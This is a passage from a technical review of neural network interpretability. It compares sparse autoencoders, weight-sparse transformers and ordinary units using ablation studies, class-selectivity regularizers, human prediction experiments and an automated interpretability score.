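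Researchers can also use this model to check SAEs against known answers, which is rarely possible. An SAE with the right number of features and the right sparsity, trained on one layer's output, found directions with an average similarity of only 0.465 to those of the real units. The best of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying the output, reached 0.709.

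In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited a model's connections instead of its activations. They forced most of its weights to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For each of several hand-crafted tasks, they then pruned the model to the part that task needs. The resulting circuits often contained units that match natural concepts, with a few simple connections between them.

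Here the number of connections is close to being a training target. If ten units in one layer feed ten in the next, an ordinary circuit can have 100 connections. If each unit may receive only three, the limit is 30, so the constraint alone would explain a drop from 100 to 30. The number of units is more informative, because a network with few connections per unit might need more units for the same task. Whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient for the task depends even less on the training constraint. A fair comparison would prune an ordinary model by the same method until it performs the task equally well. Small circuits can also be misleading because a unit may have one role in a hand-crafted task and others elsewhere.

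In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) addressed this last problem by examining single weights over the whole range of training text. The weights appeared interpretable, but a language model did the interpreting, so the result needs the same controls as other automatic explanations. Sparser weights also reduce capability at a given size. According to a summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the models are extremely expensive to train and run, and no one is likely to train frontier models this way.

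### Ordinary units as the baseline

SAEs and sparse networks both start from the premise that ordinary units are hard to interpret. In 2023 the evidence for this looked strong. Cammarata recalls that the median unit in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that his project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's figure of 90% for a recent model doesn't show how much of the change comes from better models and how much from better tools or looser standards. His experiment with InceptionV1 is more controlled. Almost no units in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret. After ordinary changes to the architecture, meant to help deep layers learn, he judged 99–100% of them interpretable, with the same model size and training data. If that holds up, a regularizer that makes an old network easier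 to interpret may achieve no more than routine changes to its architecture would. But these are one researcher's judgments, and he didn't use blind raters. He says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts, and he advises against optimising a single "cleanliness" score.

Others are unconvinced, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

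Tests that change activations give firmer evidence. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of unit activations to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also replaced units' activations with values simulated from the units' descriptions. When the units were highly active, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching them off. This test is much harder than distinguishing passages that activate a unit from random ones, because the description has to yield activations that the rest of the network can use.

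However, the sparsity figure may not generalise. The Qwen model divides its units into groups and uses only some groups for each token, and Tigges and colleagues left untouched one group that is always active. When inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in other models, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its units and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in the Qwen experiment.

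Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary units are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAEs. On one benchmark, about 100 units were enough to control the model's behaviour. This weakens the case for judging SAEs or sparse networks by small circuits alone, because ordinary networks can have small circuits too.

The choice of score also affects how ordinary units compare with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap describe a unit in Llama 3.1 that is active for questions about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the unit would seem polysemantic, and its automatic description doesn't mention John. But in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An explanation score based on when a unit fires would not capture this shared role. SAE training favours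 features that fire rarely, so comparing SAEs with ordinary units on such scores alone gives SAEs an advantage. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, so a single unit, even a readable one, seldom explains an answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested ordinary units on practical tasks. Units chosen by their descriptions and effects usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Ordinary units need no further training, so an SAE has to do better on the same tasks to justify training it.

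## What happens when units are removed or selectivity is changed

Switching a unit off tests its role in the network, which overlap scores and explanation scores don't measure. Results from image networks seem to conflict. In some studies, removing the most selective units has little effect, while in another, removing a single unit lowers a network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

### What removing a unit can show

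Ablating a unit means fixing its output at a constant, usually zero or its average, and measuring how much worse the network does. The choice of constant affects the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns that zeroing a component can cause disruptions that do not naturally occur in the network. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that zeroing units did less damage than fixing them at their average. This may be because units in their networks output zero for many inputs anyway.

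A large drop in accuracy after removing a unit shows that the network relies on it. A small drop is harder to interpret, because a duplicate unit may carry the same signal. Neuron Shapley accounts for this by estimating each unit's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added. If accuracy is 90% with at least one of two duplicates and 50% with neither, the unit added first contributes 40 points and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points.

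Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, also point out that removing a unit after training can't show whether a network needs to learn such a unit at all, because all the other weights were trained with it in place. A network trained without it might do just as well. Bau and colleagues mention network compression studies in which researchers removed many units and recovered overall accuracy by retraining.

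### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of picture with the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. If these are 6 and 2, the index is 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one.

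A unit's index can differ from how well the unit matches a concept. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. A perfect animal detector, equally active on all six animal classes and inactive on the vehicles, has an index of 0.29. A perfect wheel detector that responds equally to cars and trucks has an index of 0.8. A unit that responds to beaks, branches and patches of sky, but only in pictures of birds, has an index of 1. The index also does not reflect the strength of a unit's output, since it is a ratio and halving all the unit's activations leaves it unchanged.

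Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the rise in the network's loss with each unit's selectivity index. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective units did less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Replacing the index with mutual information, which counts information a unit carries about several classes, gave similar results.

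They concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units may mislead researchers. But they cautioned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the results may not extend to units that detect features such as wheels.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from networks that recognise 365 kinds of place or 1,000 kinds of object. In an AlexNet trained on places, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Because all classes have the same number of test pictures, a 50-point loss on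 one of the 365 place classes lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or 0.14 points.

In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half the units lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This count uses only the largest drop among 365 classes, each with just 200 test pictures, so some large drops could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer, removing one of the resulting mixtures of units, and rotating back. They again measured the largest drop among the 365 classes, and it was smaller than when they removed a real unit.

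Class selectivity again predicted overall damage poorly, and removing more selective units tended to do less damage overall. But selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class well. A unit's IoU with its best concept also predicted that damage, though less strongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units aligned with concepts contribute to many classes. They also trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. On two new networks, it was right for 38.7% of units when it used their concept scores and 38.1% when it used their class selectivity. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, although always naming the most often affected class would do better.

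These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy by 5 points on one of ten classes, and removing another lowers it by 0.5 points on all ten. Both removals lower overall accuracy by 0.5 points. Morcos and colleagues measured the drop in overall accuracy, while Zhou and colleagues also measured how concentrated it was in particular classes. Another difference is that the convolutional networks in the earlier study used batch normalization, and the AlexNet did not. Both groups found that batch normalization makes single units less specific to a class.

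### The units that matter most to a scene

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units from the VGG-16 scene classifier. Removing four units had lowered its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the network almost never mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts originally and about 7% after losing the 20 units. Its accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

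They also did the reverse, keeping those 20 units and removing the other 492. Accuracy on ski resorts fell by 3.7 points, to 77.7%, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage on others, so the drops do not come from choosing units that happened to matter for the pictures used in the ranking. But they chose the units by damage and looked up their names afterwards, so the ski resort result shows that important units can have fitting names, not that a unit with a high IoU will be important. They also report that units among the four most important for many scenes had a higher average IoU than units among the top four for one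 scene or none. A snow detector could help with many scenes, such as ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, and for the same reason its class selectivity would be lower than that of a unit that detects only ski resorts.

In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues used the labels to choose which units to change. They switched off the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree". Over 10,000 generated pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" units to high values added doors to buildings but almost never to trees. This is stronger evidence that units that match a concept well can also help to draw it, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. The evidence comes from a generator that was not trained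 to have interpretable units.

### Training for or against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the limits of ablation by changing selectivity during training. Their loss function has one extra term:

loss = task loss − α × average selectivity

They average the index over units within each layer and then across layers, so wide layers don't dominate. They leave out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. A positive α rewards selectivity, a negative α penalises it, and an α of zero gives ordinary training.

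They trained every version from 20 random seeds to separate the effect of α from chance. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of small images in 200 classes.

| Network and pictures | Cut in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.03 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no significant change |
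| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy peaked at 53.60%, compared with 51.57% for ordinary training, with an uncertainty below 0.2 points in each figure. Accuracy dropped below that of ordinary training once average selectivity, which was 0.35 under ordinary training, fell below about 0.10.

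Rewarding selectivity had the opposite effect. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet declined significantly even at the smallest positive α tested, and fell to about 25% by α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined even more sharply. Most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already dropped, so the loss doesn't seem to come from units getting a high index by staying inactive for almost every picture. Leavitt and Morcos also ruled out dead units as the cause.

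They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance and can even limit it. The evidence that it is largely unnecessary is strong, at least for image classifiers of this kind. The gain on Tiny ImageNet is less clear evidence that selectivity itself does harm, because regularizers often improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. A penalty on some other property of the activations might have helped as much.

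### Whether selectivity had moved to combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its layers, like the network whose dog and car units became two mixtures. Each unit would be less selective, but combinations of units would retain all the selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

One check used canonical correlation analysis, which measures how much two sets of activations differ after allowing for rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the layers, a penalised network should differ from an ordinary one no more than from another penalised network with a different seed. It differed more from the ordinary network at every negative α on CIFAR-10, and at all but the weakest (−0.1) on Tiny ImageNet. This rules out a pure rotation, but rotation could still be one of the penalty's effects.

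The other check looked for hidden selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation with the highest average selectivity, choosing it on one set of pictures and scoring it on another. The maximum always exceeded the selectivity of the actual units, as expected from a search. It also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

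However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect near the output. A network that classifies well must have some class-selective combinations there, because the output layer computes a weighted sum for each class. In these layers, the penalty may have done little more than spread selectivity over more units. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network can do without selective directions in the layers where people most often look for named units. Bau and colleagues, for example, found the most object detectors in VGG-16 in the last convolutional layer.

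### Selective units early in training

It is strange that networks learn selective units if they hardly need them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's blocks of layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). It fell again over the next few epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

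They then removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first three blocks, this did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, although the trend was weak in the second block. But removing units in random order did more damage at every stage of training. In the last block, removing the most selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training. This is another reason not to apply results from early layers to the late layers, where researchers usually look for objects.

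Ranadive and colleagues also applied Leavitt and Morcos's regularizer to the first three blocks, with a strong penalty (α = −20). When they applied it from the start, accuracy was significantly lower for the rest of training. When they waited even one epoch, the network was about as accurate as one trained without the regularizer. They infer that selective units are important for learning at the very start of training and are mostly a leftover afterwards. One explanation they offer is that the untrained network is nearly linear, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones.

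The timing effect is convincing, but its cause is less certain. A weak penalty of α = −1 made little difference even when applied from the start, and a strong reward for selectivity in the first four epochs also made the network much worse. Any strong extra term might disrupt training this early, whether or not it involves selectivity. Applying an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property from the first epoch would help show whether the effect is specific to selectivity.

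An interpretability regularizer's starting time is therefore part of the method. Two groups could use the same term and the same λ but report very different drops in accuracy because one switched the term on an epoch later.

### Class selectivity and clear units

These results mostly don't conflict, because the experiments test different things. Ablation tests whether a particular network uses a unit, while training with the regularizer tests whether another network could work without such units. An AlexNet can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if a differently trained network would recognise them without one, so anyone who wants to explain the AlexNet still needs to know about that unit.

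None of these studies shows whether selective units are easier or harder to understand. "Harmful" in the title of Leavitt and Morcos's paper means harmful to accuracy. A network that loses two points of accuracy might still be the better choice for a person who has to check its decisions, if its units really are clearer. Keeping accuracy high also doesn't show that a regularizer makes a network easier to understand.

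The results are also weak evidence about training for concept match, because class selectivity rewards something different. A positive α would push the perfect animal detector, whose index is 0.29, towards a single species. A negative α would barely affect that detector but would push a unit that fires only for frogs to respond to other classes too. Reducing class selectivity could therefore leave many clear units in place, or even favour units for features that several classes share. Running network dissection on networks trained with each α would show whether this happens.

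Even training for class selectivity does not always reduce accuracy. Liang and colleagues trained class-specific filters with no loss of accuracy in a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the same kind of network and the same images that Leavitt and Morcos used. Liang's gates acted only on the last convolutional layer and let similar classes share filters, whereas Leavitt and Morcos rewarded every unit in the network for preferring a single class. The choice of layers may not fully explain the difference, because Leavitt and Morcos saw a similar pattern when they applied their term only to the last three layers. The details of Liang's method also matter a great deal, as the failed rerun that lost 12 points shows.

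Ablation also falls short of confirming that a unit detects the concept it is named for. Freiesleben requires that removing a unit also remove the concept's role in the prediction, but Zhou and colleagues measured damage to scene recognition rather than to the concept itself. Removing a bed detector would be expected to worsen bedroom recognition, but so would removing a detector for pillows or curtains. A sharper test would edit the beds out of bedroom pictures and compare the network's errors with those it makes when the bed unit is turned off.

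### Regularized and ordinary networks side by side

Ablating matching units in a regularized network and an ordinary one would show whether an interpretability regularizer gives units a clearer role. Such comparisons are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026, and the recent ones concern language models.

For image networks, the best example is still Liang and colleagues' removal of "plane" filters, which stopped only the gated network from recognising planes. They removed roughly comparable numbers of filters from the gated and ordinary networks. Of the layer's 64 filters, a class in the gated network typically had about six to itself, with about four more shared between classes. The 10% removed from the ordinary network is also about six. But they chose the filters differently in each network. It would be fairer to rank the filters in both networks by how much damage removing each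 one alone does, as Bau and colleagues did.

Zhou and colleagues compared networks with and without dropout, which changes how information is spread over units but is not an interpretability regularizer. They switched off a random half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer during each training step. With dropout, the layer had far fewer interpretable units, and removing any one unit also did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The ablation result is close to circular, however, because dropout trains a network to work with units missing. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by removing more units than dropout had during training. Networks that had memorised random labels then did much worse than networks trained on real ones.

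In the most thorough recent comparison, Gao and colleagues used the same method to prune an ordinary language model and one of their weight-sparse models, which had a similar loss on Python code. They tested both on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could reach a target loss while all other units stayed fixed at their average activation. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ordinary model's.

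Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of connections, so removing units gives more independent evidence than size does. When they removed only the few units in a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task dropped sharply. They caution that fixing units at their average value is not a perfect test of whether a circuit matches the model's real computation.

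They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. In one sparse model, a unit's activation represents how deeply a list is nested, and the model computes it by averaging over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that the explanation also applied to them, even though they were not trained to have readable circuits.

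In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that convert between its activations and those of an ordinary model. They changed a channel that tracks the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary one. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, but this kind of edit tests whether a readable unit in the sparse model corresponds to anything in the ordinary one. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, so the value of sparse models may depend on such transfers.

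Two other comparisons rely on descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affect the loss in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models. They checked the descriptions on held-out text, but the figures are for individual weights rather than units. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) reports an average explanation score of 0.46 for units in a language model trained with ablation built in, compared with 0.41 for a baseline. In the higher layers, the self-ablating model's units responded to three to five types of token, compared with seven or eight in the baseline. Explanation tests tend to be easier for units that respond to fewer tokens, so the 0.05 gap could arise even if the units' contribution to the model's output did not change.

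## What people can do with the units

Ablation tests whether a network relies on a unit, but not whether a person understands the unit. To test understanding, researchers can ask people to say whether a label fits a unit, predict which new pictures will activate it, or use what they see of a network's workings to judge and correct its output.

People often guess right without any help, so a raw success rate can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore defines the value of an explanation as a difference:

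explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Debugging utility is the same difference, measured on fixing a model's errors. For agreement between raters, the survey recommends a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two raters who each accept 80% of labels at random will agree on 68% of all labels. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

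### Whether a label fits

In 2017, Bau and colleagues had people check the labels that network dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions.

People in an earlier study had written descriptions of the units. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if raters accepted its human description. For the interpretable units, they report how often raters accepted the label from network dissection and how often a second group of raters accepted the human description.

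| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, 71% of 194 units is about 138, or 54% of all units in the layer. The comparison slightly favours the human descriptions because it includes only units whose human description one group of raters had already accepted. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure in the first layer to Broden having too few colours and textures to match what people saw.

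The table doesn't show how often raters accept wrong labels. If they accepted a label taken from another unit 20% of the time, 71% would be less impressive than if they almost never did. The table also groups units that barely passed the IoU threshold with those far above it, so the ratings test the labels but not the size of the score.

The ratings validate the labels only for networks that, like this AlexNet, were not trained to raise their IoU. Without training towards Broden's labels, a unit's high overlap with "wheel" probably means that it responds to something like wheels. Training on the overlap could weaken that connection. The unit in the earlier example responds strongly to wheels and weakly to cat faces. Its 15 most activating pictures will all show wheels, so raters will accept the "wheel" label. To notice the response to cat faces, they would also need to see pictures that activate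 the unit moderately.

### Predicting which picture activates a unit

Predicting a unit's response to a new picture is harder. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

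The references were either photographs or synthetic pictures, which a program makes by repeatedly changing an image to increase the unit's activation. In an experiment with ten people, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic pictures and close to 50% without references. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs, although researchers had expected synthetic pictures to show more precisely what a unit responds to.

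In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic pictures. With only one strongly activating reference, the scores fell to 73% and about 65%. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. This weakens the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

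The task needs no labels, so it avoids the gaps in Broden's list of concepts. But success at it doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning. If a unit responds to cat faces and car fronts, the nine references would probably include both, and a participant could match a new picture of a car to the cars. Success also doesn't require a concept that people can put into words. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants found the right picture, and that they could not tell how participants did it.

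The researchers also chose the most extreme photographs, to measure the best performance people could achieve. A person who scores 92% has therefore learned to tell the pictures that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, but the test leaves out nearly all the pictures in between.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

Someone who understands what activates a unit should also know how the activation changes when that thing disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different area. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose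 the copy that activated the unit more.

The experiment had 323 crowdworkers and five conditions, which differed in the references that people saw:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67–68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the key area | 66–67% |

Explanation utility is therefore about 0.07. Comparing 67% with the 50% expected from guessing would make the references look more than twice as useful as they were.

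People could reach 60% without references because some squares cover more important things than others. A rule that always keeps the main object visible was right 63% of the time. So was a rule that requires no knowledge of the unit and covers the plainer area, such as blue sky. The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort or skill can't explain the low scores. Cohen's kappa between participants never exceeded 0.40, so they agreed more often than chance would predict but often chose differently.

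This result limits what the 92% shows. People could use the same kind of reference pictures to recognise the photographs a unit responds to most strongly, but they learned little from them about which part of a photograph mattered. If nearly every reference shows a bird, for example, a person can pick the new photograph of a bird without knowing whether the unit responds to the beak, the feathers or the branch.

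The occlusion task would suit filters trained to mark one object part, because it tests whether people can identify the part. But accuracy tended to rise when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. A filter with one compact peak would probably lose more activation when a square covers that peak, so the task could become easier even if people understood the filter no better. Comparing filters for which the two squares produce similar differences in activation would control for this.

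### Newer and larger networks

Larger networks might have clearer units, because they have more units to divide their concepts among. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet pictures and others from 400 million pictures with captions. The experiment covered 767 units, each seen by 30 of the more than 1,900 participants.

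With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse than the oldest, GoogLeNet. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered practically relevant, so the experiment could have missed smaller ones.

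Then they made the task harder for two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50. The references stayed the same, but the new photographs came from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting with the 99th percentile. That is still a strong activation, since only about 13,000 of 1.3 million pictures activate the unit more. But accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and came close to guessing when they were synthetic pictures.

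The drop in a unit's accuracy had little to do with how easy the unit was at first, so ranking units by the easy test may not identify the ones people understand over a wider range. The activations formed one smooth distribution without a separate group at the top, so the drop doesn't seem to come from a switch to a different behaviour.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether people do better on units whose activation maps have a clear, localised peak, or on units that few inputs activate. Neither property reliably predicted how well people did.

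The training methods described earlier use both guesses. Zhang and colleagues reward each filter for having a single peak, and SAE training rewards features for being active rarely. The finding doesn't refute these methods, because it comes from networks not trained for either property, and a strong regularizer could produce peaks or sparsity well beyond the range in that sample. But the finding removes one reason for assuming that a more peaked or sparser unit is clearer, which makes a direct test with people more important.

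### A machine that takes the test

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with a program. Its Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses DreamSim, a model trained partly on human similarity judgments to estimate how similar two pictures look.

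Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating references, E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a picture q and the pictures in E. The program first calculates how much better each new photograph fits the strong references than the weak ones:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the photograph that really activates the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other, the probability of a right answer is

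p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

The MIS is the average of p over 20 such tests. The constant k sets how strongly p depends on the difference between Δ(q⁺) and Δ(q⁻), and the researchers fitted it to human results for 5% of the units. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.30, Δ(q⁻) is −0.10, and the difference is 0.40. If k is 6, p is 0.92.

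The correlation between the MIS and human accuracy was 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. For single units, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because accuracy based on 30 answers is noisy.

The figure for whole networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because two older similarity models matched the network averages as well as DreamSim did, even though they reached only about 0.5 and 0.7 for single units. A score can therefore rank networks correctly and still be unreliable for individual units.

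Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to make predictions. They selected the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 and the low-scoring ones about 0.6. They then tested these units on 236 new participants, whose accuracy came close to the predicted values. This is a much better test than a correlation on existing data, because they made the predictions before anyone answered.

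The MIS made it possible to compare 835 networks with more than 70 million units in total. GoogLeNet had the highest average MIS. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower MIS (correlation of about −0.54). Wider layers tended to score higher, though other differences between layers may contribute.

### Why the match may not survive training

The researchers hope someone will find a version of the MIS that gradient descent can optimise, so that designers can train networks to be interpretable. They also warn that this could produce networks that "ace our metric" but whose workings remain obscure.

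The experiment with 236 people shows that mild optimisation is safe. The 42 units picked from GoogLeNet's 7,000 were the top 0.6%, and people still found them easy. Dividing 0.80 by 0.82 to allow for noise in the human answers gives a correlation of about 0.98 between the MIS and human accuracy. At that correlation, keeping less than about the top 22% could already be harmful in the strong case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, where the discrepancy takes extreme values. Selecting units by MIS therefore looks more like their benign case.

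Training differs from selection because it creates new units instead of choosing among existing ones. Ordinary training does not reward a network for exploiting the differences between DreamSim's similarity ratings and people's judgments. If the loss included the MIS, gradient descent would favour units whose top pictures DreamSim rates as similar, whether or not they look alike to people. Repeating the experiment with new participants after training would reveal any such mismatch.

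Another problem is that the MIS uses only the 200 most and 200 least activating pictures for each unit, about 0.03% of ImageNet. A network could get a high score by responding consistently to those pictures while remaining hard to predict on the rest. People would not notice this in a test with the same pictures, because they would also score well. Zimmermann and colleagues can compute the MIS for less extreme pictures, and a training target should at least include some of them.

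A regularizer can also raise the MIS by making the network learn less. When Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 during training, the score was already above chance before training began, apparently because many units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. A regularized network with lower accuracy could score higher for the same reason, so the fair comparison is with an unregularized network whose training stopped at the same accuracy.

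### Judging whether the network is right

People rarely want to predict a unit's activation for its own sake. A doctor who uses a network to read scans, for example, needs to know when to trust its answer. Experiments on such tasks mostly use explanations of whole predictions instead of single units, but they test the same assumption, that a better automatic score means more help for people.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a picture correctly. Participants saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the decision, or the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The main study had 320 lay participants. About half judged everyday ImageNet pictures, and the rest judged dog breeds.

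| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM uses the network's last activation maps and their effect on the answer. Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. The heatmap of the most noticeable object comes from a separate program that doesn't use the ResNet-34, so it can't explain the network's decision. This heatmap did about as well as GradCAM on ImageNet and slightly better on dogs.

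These figures come from a deliberately difficult set of pictures. The network was right on a third of them and wrong on the rest, including a third that the researchers had altered to fool it. Anyone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67%, better than every group did on dogs.

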